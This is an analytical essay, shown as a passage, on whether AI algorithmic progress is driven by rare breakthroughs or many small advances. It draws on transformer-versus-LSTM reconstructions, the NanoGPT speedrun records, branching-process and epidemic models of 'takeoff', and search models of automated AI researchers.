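These shares are as concentrated as if about 1.8 equal advances had produced all the progress. Averaging makes a year of 400 similar advances very predictable, but it has little effect when progress is this concentrated.

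### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The 352× figure is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Anson Ho, who led the 22,000× estimate, called an earlier version of this step "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though he thinks scale-dependence is probably real.

A small inaccuracy in the exponents changes the total greatly over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction. When they required the curves to match the error measured at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

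The two big shifts' share of the total varies much less than the total itself. If the other changes stay at 2.6×, that share ranges from about 85% to 91% in the first case and from 66% to 93% in the second. Even if a long tail of small ideas accounted for the whole 6.5-fold gap between 3,360× and 22,000×, the two shifts would still supply 72%.

The concentration nearly disappears if one compares individual training runs at the scale of the experiments instead of fitted curves. The modern transformer then beats the LSTM by 5.9× and the 2017-style transformer by 2.7×. The move from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer therefore gave about 2.2×, less than the 2.7× from the four later changes combined. So the claim that one architecture dominates rests mainly on the different slopes of the fitted curves.

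The LSTM's slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the older rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

The 2× gain for mixture of experts may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 operations and 20× at 10^20, both growing with scale. If the table used 7×, a few advances would still account for most of the progress. The two original shifts would supply 76% of the gain, and adding mixture of experts would bring that share to 97%.

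Better training data could change this conclusion more, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, although he saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim by training small models on every combination of seven yearly model recipes and seven yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

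Those two gains multiply to 44×, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15× as efficient as the 2019 recipe with the 2019 data. Here too, the separate gains overstate the combined one. Their study also starts in 2019, after the move to the transformer, and they suspect that careful data selection helps large models less than small ones. Still, filtering web pages tends to improve in many small steps, so a reconstruction that leaves it out will make progress look more dependent on large jumps than it was.

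### A smooth trend from one old idea

Epoch's estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months had suggested steady progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that steadiness came from growth in training computation (C). It grew about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows as C^0.33, would rise by about 60% a year. An analyst who measured efficiency against the LSTM would record rapid progress every year after 2017 even without any new algorithmic ideas.

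In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also suspects double counting in the faster rates that AI companies report. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company may count this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though it has already counted the extra chips in full.

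Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and readers of his post raised serious objections. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of that team answered that the paper was meant to explain only the period up to 2023. Another reader thought that experiments at such a small scale could easily miss large benefits.

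In a 2025 statement that Byrnes disputes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that save computation, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and once in a while very large ones of about 10×. It takes about 12.6 gains of 1.2×, multiplied together, to equal one 10× gain. The large improvements therefore contribute more progress than the small ones only if there are fewer than about 13 small ones for each large one. Amodei gave no counts, so his description is consistent with either the small or the large improvements contributing more.

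Estimates of the average return to research also rely on measured trends. Cunningham and colleagues set that return at 1 partly because efficiency had roughly tripled each year. If some of the tripling came from applying larger budgets to old ideas, research alone achieved less, and the return with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than 1. Forethought notes that the inference could also be wrong in the other direction, since larger budgets may open up ideas unlike any in the record.

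### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speedup of about 31×. On average, each record was about 4.6% faster than the one before.

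METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by how hard each idea would be to think of. Shallow ideas include upgrading a software library. Moderate ideas require some expertise to adapt a known method, deep ideas are new or borrowed unexpectedly from another area, and breakthroughs are new research that others go on to use widely. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the third record and that the makers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted.

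Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about 21× of the 31×. If these figures multiplied, that would be 89% of the gain in logarithms, and if they added up it would be 68%. METR's other classification, by where each idea came from, settles it:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
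| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | 14% |

The three speedups multiply to 32×, which matches the total apart from rounding, so the 89% figure is right. All the deep ideas and breakthroughs together gave a speedup of only about 1.5×.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 88% and the 89% measure different things, because Gundlach and colleagues ranked advances by how much they saved, while METR ranked them by how hard they were to think of. A shallow idea can still give a big gain. Record 12, for example, was about 30% faster because it adopted a newly released software tool for attention, the transformer's method of relating words to one another. METR counts this as a shallow contribution because the contestant only had to switch to the tool, though building the tool was sophisticated work.

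The speedrun also started in 2024 with a transformer, so no contestant could repeat the largest shift in the other study, which had happened seven years earlier. Because the size of the model is fixed, any advance that helps mainly at larger scale would look ordinary. In this respect the speedrun is a good sample of what happens between paradigm changes, but it can't show how often those changes happen or how much they contribute.

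Copying also hides the unevenness. A technique that a contestant takes from a paper looks like an easy step in the contest, but a research group may have spent years developing it. About 20 of the records were inventions, and their average gain was around 2.4%, compared with about 5.4% for the others. Early contestants were catching up with published research, which is faster than adding to it.

METR's records also include only successes, so they understate how unequal the attempts were. If contestants tried ten ideas for each record they set, nine in ten attempts would have achieved nothing. Even if every successful idea gave the same gain, the attempts would be about as unequal as infections are when k is 0.1. Leaving out the failures is like measuring superspreading without counting the people who infected nobody. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues has the same problem, since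 nobody has a list of the architectures that researchers tried and abandoned between 2012 and 2023.

Both studies also have to decide what counts as one advance. The transformer combined attention, residual connections and other parts that researchers had already published separately. If its 352× gain were divided into five equal steps, each would be about 3.2×, a little smaller than the Chinchilla correction. Progress across the whole reconstruction would then be as spread out as seven equal advances instead of two. Someone who counts each published paper as an advance will therefore find more even progress than someone who counts each architecture, even with the same data.

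The two results are therefore compatible. Most of the time, progress came in steps of a few per cent, many of them easy to copy. Once or twice in a decade, a change in design was worth more than all of those steps together, at least for those who could afford to train at large scale. The claim about design changes rests on an extrapolation and a single architecture.

### The sizes of record improvements

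Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected a larger but older sample of 1,552 improvements to the best score on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They mainly wanted to forecast records, and first developed their method on 1,731 video game world records.

The power law in Erdil and Sevilla's title describes how improvements shrink as records accumulate, which is different from the fat tail in the dispute over COVID-19. On a typical machine-learning benchmark, the tenth improvement is about a quarter as large as the first, while in video games it is about a twentieth. They couldn't tell whether improvements in machine learning shrink according to a power law or an exponential curve, because even the longest series has only 13 improvements.

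The more relevant number is the standard deviation of the logarithm of an improvement's size, which is about 1.08 after the model allows for the benchmark and the number of earlier records. An improvement one standard deviation above the typical one is therefore nearly three times as large. On these figures, the largest fifth of improvements supply about 59% of the total. That is slightly more unequal than infections with a k of 1, but much less unequal than COVID-19 infections may be.

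According to Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, about one in fifty improvements should be more than ten times larger than recent ones. This estimate assumes that the variation the model doesn't explain follows a lognormal distribution, whose tail is not fat. On the same assumption, about one in 100,000 improvements would be a hundred times larger. If the sizes beyond tenfold instead followed a power law with an exponent of 1, about one in 500 would be that large, or roughly two of the 967 improvements that the model was fitted to. Even then, a sample of that size would contain no hundredfold improvements about one time in seven, so it can't rule out a fat tail.

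Benchmark records probably also understate the largest advances. A new architecture can set records on dozens of benchmarks as people apply it to different tasks. It then appears in the dataset as dozens of medium-sized improvements instead of one very large advance.

### Patents and citations

Hanson proposed comparing how concentrated citations are in machine learning with how concentrated they are in other fields. His proposal rests on a finding reported in *Science* that most fields follow the same curve, roughly a lognormal, when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that recent machine learning would not be much more uneven than most fields have been.

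Nobody appears to have published a test of that prediction, though the data exist. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Citation Networks with Other Disciplines*, a student project by Aggarwal, Gul and Wu, used a collection of 1.9 million papers from 1991 to 2022 covering eight disciplines.

The test would need some care, because the distribution of citations varies with the field, the year, the journal and the institution, according to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations. Fields also differ in how often people cite. Suppose that papers in two fields are equally unequal in merit, with a k of 1, but one field averages 2 citations per paper and the other 20. The variance divided by the squared average is 1/average + 1/k, which is 1.5 in the first field and 1.05 in the second. The first looks more unequal only because chance matters more when numbers are small,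 just as Rwanda's data made COVID-19 transmission look more concentrated than it was.

Researchers are also more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which could make citations more unequal than the ideas behind them.

Hanson later suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. In 2007 the economists Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen estimated tail exponents of between 3 and 5 for patent citations and around 0.7 for the money that patents earn. An exponent of 3 to 5 means that the variance is finite and no single patent accounts for much of the total in a large sample. At 0.7, even the mean is infinite, and the total value of a set of patents is on average only about 3.3 times that of the most valuable one, however many patents there are.

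This gap strengthens the objection that ordinary-looking citation counts in machine learning could hide very unequal advances. But earnings are an imperfect measure of technical merit, because a patent's income also depends on the size of the market and the strength of its legal protection. For example, a drug that slightly improves on its predecessor can earn billions. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI advances, whose value companies mostly keep secret.

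### Size and offspring

All of this evidence measures how much each advance improved something, not how many further advances it led to, and a large improvement can lead to few further advances.

Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, made the NanoGPT model train about 9% faster, roughly twice the gain from an average record. It gave other contestants nothing new to build on except the faster time. Muon, an optimiser, can't have sped up training in the contest by more than about 1.5×, since that is the total for all deep ideas and breakthroughs. But it later led to at least one further advance, MuonClip, a variant that makes very long training runs more stable and that Kimi K2's developers used. Companies that adopt Muon add to its offspring, the advances it leads to, only if they find something new with it.

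Some of the work that makes the most later advances possible may barely register as a gain in efficiency. Patel and Han suggest that better model recipes mainly helped developers use more computation, by keeping training runs from breaking down as models, runs and clusters of chips grew. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, such a change might save a few per cent at small scale. But without it, developers might not have been able to train the larger models on which the next ideas depended.

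The transformer seems to have been exceptional in both respects. Every other change in the reconstruction, from Chinchilla scaling to the four later components, improves transformers or the way people train them. The accounting by size counts these changes separately and credits them with 28% of the gain, but in a family tree of advances, many of them would be the transformer's descendants. Its value was hard to see in advance, since a small-scale test would have shown an advantage of only 2× to 8×. If researchers choose what to build on based on small experiments, an advance with large potential may have few descendants for years, until budgets grow.

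A citation usually means that a later paper drew on an earlier one in some way. Hanson's test of how big advances are would therefore be better evidence of how many further advances each one leads to. It would still be a rough guide, because many citations are courtesies or background reading, and a paper with a thousand citations may have directly enabled only three or four new methods.

Nobody appears to have counted the offspring of each advance in a set of AI advances, so there is no estimate of k for AI research. The speedrun would be a reasonable place to start. Each of its 77 records comes with the changed code and a description, often with links to the papers behind the idea, so someone could work out which records made later ones possible and draw the tree. The newest records would pose the same problem that Taube and colleagues met at the ends of outbreak diagrams, because they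 have had no time to produce descendants.

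## Do breakthroughs decide whether progress takes off, or only when?

Even without an estimate of k for AI research, we can calculate how breakthroughs would affect takeoff under different assumptions about how they work. We can remove breakthroughs from the calculation, or change how often they occur, and see whether takeoff no longer happens or only happens at a different time.

### Many lines with separate luck

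Suppose first that each line of advances has its own luck, as the extinction equation assumes. At an R of 1.1 and a k of 0.1, the chance that every line dies out falls quickly as the number of lines grows:

| Lines under way | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | about 4 in 100 million |

In a field with ten lines of research, all ten will probably die out by chance. But people would start new ones, so bad luck would only delay takeoff, unless R falls back below 1 before a chain takes hold.

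With a thousand lines, luck still affects the date a little. After many generations, the standard deviation of the total number of advances, relative to its expected value, is

√(V / (N × R × (R − 1)))

where V is the variance in offspring numbers and N is the number of lines at the start. Here V is 13.2, so the result is about 35%. At 10% growth per generation, that moves the schedule by three or four generations, or nearly two years if a generation takes six months. At an R of 2 the shift is about a fifth of a generation.

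Single breakthroughs matter even less. In the earlier example, one advance in 100 is a breakthrough that leads to 12 others, and the rest lead to 0.95 on average. A thousand advances would then include about ten breakthroughs and lead to about 1,060 others. Without one of the ten, the total would be about 1,049, still above 1,000. So takeoff can depend on a steady supply of breakthroughs but not on any particular one. Counting that supply in the average favours the view that the average decides.

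### When the same luck hits every line

A funding slump, a chip shortage or a new architecture that everyone adopts affects many lines of research at once. The luck of each line is therefore not independent, and adding more lines doesn't average out these shocks.

Suppose R is the same for every line in a given generation, and that it is 0.8 in nine generations out of ten, on average, and 5 in the tenth. The mean is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.22, which is above the threshold of 1. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so nine generations at 0.8 and one at 5 multiply the number of lines by 0.8^9 × 5, or about 0.67. A typical run of ten generations therefore loses about a third of the lines.

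Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the long-run result depends on the average logarithm of R. Here that is 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 5, or about −0.04. *On Branching Processes in Random Environments* (Smith and Wilkinson, 1969) proves that extinction is certain when this average is zero or less. If it is above zero, a chain can last, provided the worst generations do not come too close to wiping it out. *On Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Athreya and Karlin, 1971) extends this theory of extinction.

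If each advance had its own 10% chance of a mean of 5 offspring and otherwise had a mean of 0.8, a single line would have about an 18% chance of lasting, and at least one of a thousand lines would almost certainly last. With the same numbers but shared luck, all thousand would eventually die out.

The mean of 1.22 is correct, but hardly any history grows at that rate. After 100 generations, the expected number of lines is about 430 million times the starting number, while the typical history has shrunk to about 2% of its starting number. Only about one history in 25,000 reaches the expected value, because that takes at least 24 good generations instead of the usual ten.

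For a lasting chain to be possible, about one generation in eight would have to be good, instead of one in ten, so here the frequency of exceptional periods does decide whether progress takes off. But the effect of a boom grows only with the logarithm of R, so a very large one helps less than its size suggests. Doubling R in the good generations, from 5 to 10, helps no more than raising it in the poor ones from 0.8 to 0.864, so someone who wants the chain to last should care about ordinary generations at least as much as exceptional ones.

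AI laboratories share some but not all of their luck. Comets and Yoshida (2009), in *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment*, studied a model in which individuals move around a grid and the conditions for having offspring vary by place and time, so only neighbours share their luck. The chance of survival lies between its values for fully shared and fully separate luck, and some populations survive even though the average logarithm of the expected number of offspring at any one place is negative.

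A simpler calculation shows how quickly separation helps. Divide the lines into equal groups, give each group its own good and poor generations, and spread all offspring evenly over the groups again each time:

| Groups with separate luck | Average logarithm of growth | Typical change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.040 | −4% |
| 2 | +0.027 | +3% |
| 3 | +0.065 | +7% |
| 10 | +0.148 | +16% |
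| Unlimited | +0.199 | +22% |

Two groups are enough to give a chain that would certainly die out a chance of surviving. For AI research, this would mean that laboratories that pursue different approaches and publish what works can sustain a chain that would die out if they all followed the same approach. Secrecy would remove most of the benefit, because gains in a lucky group would no longer reach the unlucky ones.

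### How long the long run is

The average logarithm determines the long-run outcome, but that outcome may come far too late to matter. In the example, after 20 generations (ten years at six months each), about a third of histories have more lines than they started with, and about 13% have at least 17 times as many. An observer in one of those histories would see a boom and have no reason to think it was bound to fade.

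Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals whose growth rate switched at random between two values. They fixed the geometric mean, the growth factor that corresponds to the average logarithm, at 0.95, so every population was sure to die out eventually. Even so, a larger share was still alive after 100 generations when the two growth rates were further apart, because larger swings give some populations a lucky run that keeps them alive longer.

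Shared bad luck can also wipe out a large population. According to *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008), if the average logarithm is exactly zero and extreme shocks are common enough, extinction typically comes from one disastrous generation, and the population may be exponentially large just before it.

Extinction is rarely as final in research as in an epidemic, though. An infected person can pass on a virus for days or weeks, while a published idea can lead to something new decades later. People also keep starting new lines of work. A field with the growth rates in the example would therefore not vanish. Until something raised the average logarithm above zero, it would go through slow periods and bursts, and every burst would fade.

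### A discovery that moves the limit

The two calculations above treat breakthroughs as advances that lead to unusually many others or as temporary good periods. A discovery could instead change the conditions for all later research. Burtsev's model represents this as a jump in the limit of the research paradigm, which raises R_AI in proportion to the room for progress it adds.

How much this matters depends on *a*, the strength of the boost that AI gives to research. Take a system at Burtsev's level for human-like general ability, which is 0.5 on a scale where the limit is 1. A discovery then raises the limit to 1.5, which doubles the remaining room. His formula gives these results for his four scenarios:

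| Boost *a* | R_AI before | R_AI after | Rise in the limit needed to pass 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 2.98 | none |
| 15 | 3.72 | 7.45 | none |

The discovery decides whether the loop amplifies itself in only one case, when *a* is 3, where raising the limit by 17% would be enough. When *a* is 0.5, a discovery would have to make the limit four and a half times as high. A breakthrough is therefore decisive only within a range below the threshold, and that range is wider for larger breakthroughs.

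A discovery could have the same effect without moving the limit. Burtsev's parameter β (beta) describes how sharply research gets harder near the limit, and he sets it at 2. If *a* is 3, a discovery that lowered β to 1.4 would raise R_AI from 0.74 to 1.06.

The effect is temporary in either case, because R_AI falls again as capability nears the new limit. In the scenario with an *a* of 3, the first episode of self-amplification ends at a capability of about 0.30. If the discovery comes at a capability of 0.5, a second episode runs from there to about 0.83, just past the level he uses for superintelligence. A third episode would need another discovery. He describes such a sequence as one possible path, in which each new paradigm creates opportunities that research later uses up.

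Takeoff could then consist of several bursts, each dependent on its own breakthrough. A single discovery might determine whether the first burst happens but not whether progress keeps accelerating.

### Who finds the discovery

Burtsev's model takes the jump as given. But if the discovery has to come from ordinary research, as in the earlier example of one insight per 10,000 advances, its probability depends on the average.

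Epidemiologists face the same problem with animal viruses that spread poorly among people. Breban (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, calculated the chance that a chain with an R below 1 produces a mutant that can start an epidemic. If the mutation is rare, this chance is about

m × (1 − p) / (1 − R)

Here m is the chance that a case mutates before it recovers, and p is the chance that the mutant's own chain dies out. The denominator comes from the average length of the original chain, which is 1/(1 − R) cases.

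Take an m of 0.001 and a mutant with a reproduction number of 2, which in Breban's model has an even chance of dying out. His exact formula, which stays accurate close to the threshold, gives the following:

| R of the original virus | Chance that one case leads to an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.48% |
| 0.95 | 0.86% |
| 0.99 | 1.8% |

Making the mutant as infectious as possible would at most double these chances, because its chain of infections already takes hold half the time. Raising the original virus's reproduction number from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies them by more than eight. Breban concludes that this number matters more than the mutation rate or the mutant's infectiousness.

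If research works this way, ordinary advances can't cause takeoff themselves, but they are still necessary because they create the chances to find the breakthrough that does.

An epidemic becomes much less likely if the virus needs several mutations and gains nothing until it has them all. Each additional mutation required multiplies the probability by roughly m/(1 − R), as long as that ratio is small. When R is 0.9 and m is 0.001, the ratio is 1/100, so a virus that needs two mutations is about a hundred times less likely to cause an epidemic than one that needs only one. The same holds for a missing ingredient of intelligence that is useless until two separate ideas are in place, unless researchers pursue the second idea deliberately. The factor of 100 is too pessimistic for research because viruses can't do that.

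### Fertility that runs in families

A breakthrough might lead to more further improvements only among those that descend from it. The extinction equation assumes this doesn't happen, but Taube and colleagues found preliminary signs of something similar among superspreaders.

Bertoin and Mallein (2023), in *Reinforced Galton-Watson processes II*, studied a population in which fertility is partly hereditary, as it appears to be in many human populations. Each individual picks one of its ancestors at random. With some probability, called c here, it has the same number of children as that ancestor. Otherwise it draws a number from a fixed distribution, as in the ordinary model. They proved that the population can last if

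sum over j of [(1 − c) × j × ν(j) / (1 − c × j)] > 1

where ν(j) is the probability of drawing j children, and c times the largest possible number of children is below 1. In a simpler version, where individuals can copy only their own parent, the condition is exact: the population can last if it holds and is sure to die out if it doesn't.

Without copying, the sum is R. Copying leaves the contribution of individuals with one child unchanged and multiplies the contribution of larger families by a factor that grows with family size.

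Suppose 20% of advances lead to nothing, 79% lead to one other advance, and 1% are breakthroughs that lead to 12. The average, R, is 0.79 + 0.12, or 0.91, so without inheritance every chain would end. If each advance has a 3.75% chance (c) of copying its parent, the breakthroughs' contribution rises from 0.12 to 0.21 and the sum reaches exactly 1. At that point, an advance that follows from a breakthrough has a 4.7% chance of being a breakthrough itself, compared with 1% for an advance that starts a new line. Any more copying makes a lasting chain possible, but a researcher who studied only newly started lines would still measure an average of 0.91 and wrongly conclude that takeoff was impossible.

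The more advances a breakthrough leads to, the less often they need to copy it for breakthroughs to sustain themselves. If c, the chance that a child copies its parent, times the largest number of children is at least 1, breakthroughs sustain themselves no matter how few advances everything else leads to. Even if only one advance in a hundred thousand were a breakthrough, that would be enough if it led to 100 advances that each had a 1% chance of copying it. Bertoin and Mallein show that if the number of children has no upper limit, any chance of copying, however small, gives the population a chance of lasting.

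This is the strongest argument that exceptions matter among cases with a finite average. Here, breakthroughs decide whether takeoff happens, and the usual average doesn't capture their effect.

### When the average has no value

If offspring numbers have a tail exponent α of 1 or less, their mean is infinite, so research has no finite average return to estimate. A measured average would keep rising as researchers added data. With an α of 0.7, a sample ten times as large typically gives an average about 2.7 times as high.

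Harris, Johnston and Pardo (2026), in *Behaviour near explosion in continuous-time Galton-Watson trees*, describe populations like this in which individuals live for random lengths of time. If the mean number of offspring is only just infinite, growth is doubly exponential, with the logarithm of the population growing about 2.7-fold per average lifetime. A population of 100 would reach roughly 270,000 after one average lifetime and about 600 trillion after two.

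If α is below 1, the population explodes, becoming infinite within a finite time. Harris and colleagues show that a single line of descent is responsible, because at any moment before the explosion just one living individual will go on to have infinitely many descendants. Births along this line become more frequent and larger as the explosion approaches. With an α of 0.7, the line has about five births between a tenth and a hundredth of a lifetime before the explosion, and births become roughly 2,000 times larger each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold. In one of their simulations with this α, the population passed 100,000 after about five lifetimes and exploded shortly afterwards.

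Their model excludes individuals without offspring, so no chain can die out. When such individuals are included, an infinite average doesn't guarantee takeoff. *Branching random walk with infinite progeny mean*, a 2019 study, allows for extinction in populations with an infinite average. For example, suppose nine advances in ten lead to nothing, and the number of advances the tenth leads to follows a simple power law with an α of 0.5 (the Sibuya distribution). The survival probability s then satisfies s = 0.1 × √s, which gives 1%, so 99% of chains die out even though the average number of offspring is infinite.

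No research field can have an infinite average, because it has a limited number of people and machines to follow up an idea. But if α is below 1, that limit determines the average. If 3 advances in 100 are fertile and α is 0.7, R is about 0.3 when an advance can lead to at most 100 others, 0.7 when the maximum is 1,000, and 1.5 when it is 10,000. Adding researchers would then push the loop past the threshold even if their ideas didn't improve, which can't happen in Burtsev's model.

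If the average is infinite, the exceptions decide whether and when takeoff happens, and which line causes it. But an infinite average requires a more extreme distribution than most of the evidence supports. Of the tail exponents measured for disease, citations and patents, only the one for patent earnings is clearly below 1.

### Which assumption fits AI research

Ordinary improvements look most like many separate lines of progress, each with its own luck. Dozens of people contributed steps of a few per cent to the NanoGPT speedrun, and there is no sign that progress depended on any one of them. If AI research consisted only of such improvements, the average would decide whether progress takes off.

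The move to the transformer, by contrast, changed the conditions for later work in nearly every laboratory, as a jump in Burtsev's limit would. Its value also kept growing, unlike that of a burst that spreads and fades. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the older LSTM design was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets, and they extrapolate to several hundredfold by 2023. They conclude that gains of this kind need continued investment in computation. If budgets stopped growing, every line of work that relies on larger scale would lose part of its return at the same time, which is a common shock.

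AI research therefore seems closest to a mix of steady progress within a paradigm and rare paradigm changes that affect everyone, with growth in computing power as a shared condition. The evidence for those rare changes is thin, and the evidence for inherited fertility, the idea that major breakthroughs tend to lead to other major breakthroughs, is weaker still. The transformer's descendants include Chinchilla scaling, the second-largest shift in the reconstruction, but one pair could easily be chance.

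If this picture is right, a breakthrough's effect depends on how close the loop already is to the takeoff threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 9% gain per point of capability. Takeoff needs 15%, so their estimate implies a loop strength of about 0.6 on a scale where takeoff begins at 1. Eth and Davidson's range for the return to research with a fixed stock of chips would put the strength anywhere between 0.3 and 1.2. A discovery that doubled the loop's strength would leave it below the threshold if it started at 0.3, carry it across if it started at 0.6, and only speed up a takeoff already under way if it started at 1.2.

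The loop also appears to be getting stronger without any new paradigm. If its strength keeps rising until it reaches 1, breakthroughs will decide when takeoff happens, but not whether it does. If it levels off at 0.7 or 0.8 because ideas are getting harder to find, the arrival of a new paradigm could decide whether takeoff happens at all.

A family tree of advances, with a record of which ones made which others possible, would help tell the assumptions apart:

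| Assumption | What the tree would show |
|---|---|
| Separate luck | Average offspring per advance stays about the same from year to year, apart from chance |
| Common shocks | Offspring numbers rise and fall together across laboratories and topics |
| A moving limit | After a breakthrough, later advances of most kinds have more offspring, then gradually fewer |
| Inherited fertility | Children of fertile advances have more offspring than other advances of the same age |
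| Infinite average | The estimated average keeps rising as the tree grows |

Some of these patterns would be hard to tell apart. The number of AI researchers and the supply of chips both grew rapidly after 2017, so a rise in offspring numbers after the transformer could be due to that growth as much as to the new design. Comparisons within a single year avoid most of this problem, so inherited fertility is the easiest pattern to test.

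It might not take much data, either. Ten breakthroughs with 12 offspring each would have 120 children. If one advance in 100 is a breakthrough and fertility isn't inherited, about one of those children should be a breakthrough. With just enough inheritance to bring the earlier example to the threshold, between five and six should be. The chance of finding four or more would be about 3% without inheritance and about 80% with it.

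## Can automated researchers find the rare ideas?

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it has chips for. If takeoff depends on a few exceptional ideas, the company could run many copies and wait for one to find an idea as important as the transformer. How well this would work depends mainly on how much ideas vary in value and whether the copies would explore different ones.

### Research as repeated draws

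Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treated research as a search. Each attempt is a draw from a probability distribution of possible techniques, and people use the best technique found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, worked out how quickly the best technique improves as the number of draws, K, grows.

Let p(x) be the chance that a single draw is better than x, and let Z be the best of the K draws. Jones proved that as K grows, the distribution of K × p(Z) approaches a fixed distribution with an average of 1, whatever distribution the ideas come from. So if K rises a hundredfold, a single draw typically becomes about a hundred times less likely to beat Z.

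How far away that point is depends on the tail. With a power law, p(x) falls as x^(−α), so the best idea grows by a factor of 100^(1/α). That is about 21.5 if α is 1.5 and 4.6 if α is 3. With an exponential tail, a hundredfold increase only adds a fixed amount, about 4.6 times the value of an average idea. The table shows the growth of the typical best idea:

| Distribution of ideas | From 100 to 10,000 draws | From 10,000 to 1 million draws |
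|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 21.5× | 21.5× |
| Power law, α = 3 | 4.6× | 4.6× |
| Lognormal | 4.3× | 3.0× |
| Exponential | 1.9× | 1.5× |

The lognormal row uses the spread of 1.08 that Erdil and Sevilla found in improvements to machine-learning records. Their data covered only successful improvements, so the spread across all ideas that researchers try could be quite different.

The expected number of new bests is the same in every row. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K for any distribution, so we should expect about 4.6 new bests between 100 draws and 10,000. The tail determines only how much better each one is. On average, a new best is three times as good as the old one with an α of 1.5, and better by the value of one average idea with an exponential tail.

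Counting only the best idea makes sense for rival designs, such as the LSTM and the transformer, because a developer uses one or the other. But many improvements to AI systems can be combined. A hundred times as many draws produce a hundred times as many ideas above any given size, so thin tails are less of an obstacle when the ideas can be combined.

### Are ideas fat-tailed?

Kortum had to assume that the quality of ideas follows a power law to explain steady economic growth from an exponentially growing number of researchers. Jones showed that a thin-tailed distribution is enough if ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. Seven new ingredients multiply it by 128, a bigger increase in ideas to try than 100 times as many researchers would provide.

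The two models make different predictions about patents. If ideas follow a power law, each new best idea is a large proportional improvement, and a constant number of patents a year can sustain growth. This looked right when Kortum was writing, because American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000 of the 390,000 patents granted. "Breakthrough" patents, identified from their text as novel and related to later inventions, rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. Jones takes this rise as evidence for many small ideas from a thin-tailed distribution, although he accepts that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent.

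Patents across the whole economy are only indirect evidence about AI, and whether the tail looks fat also depends on the unit. If the logarithm of an efficiency gain has an exponential tail, the gain itself has a power-law tail, so the same ideas can have a thin tail when measured by the logarithm and a fat one when measured by the resulting efficiency.

### When extra draws add little

The formulas assume that draws are independent. Jones thinks his results would probably still hold if recipes with shared ingredients had similar values, as long as the correlation faded quickly. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so their ideas may be much more alike than the ideas of a thousand people.

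People search for ideas in different ways. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who together set 25 of the first 82 records. One rarely reads papers and instead looks for oddities in the trained model's weights, hunting for strange ideas that nobody has published. The other reads nearly everything on a subject and adapts what they find.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick every apple up to a certain height. The robots may find apples that people overlooked, but adding more robots doesn't bring higher apples within reach. As a result, one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans," according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a linked version of the same note.

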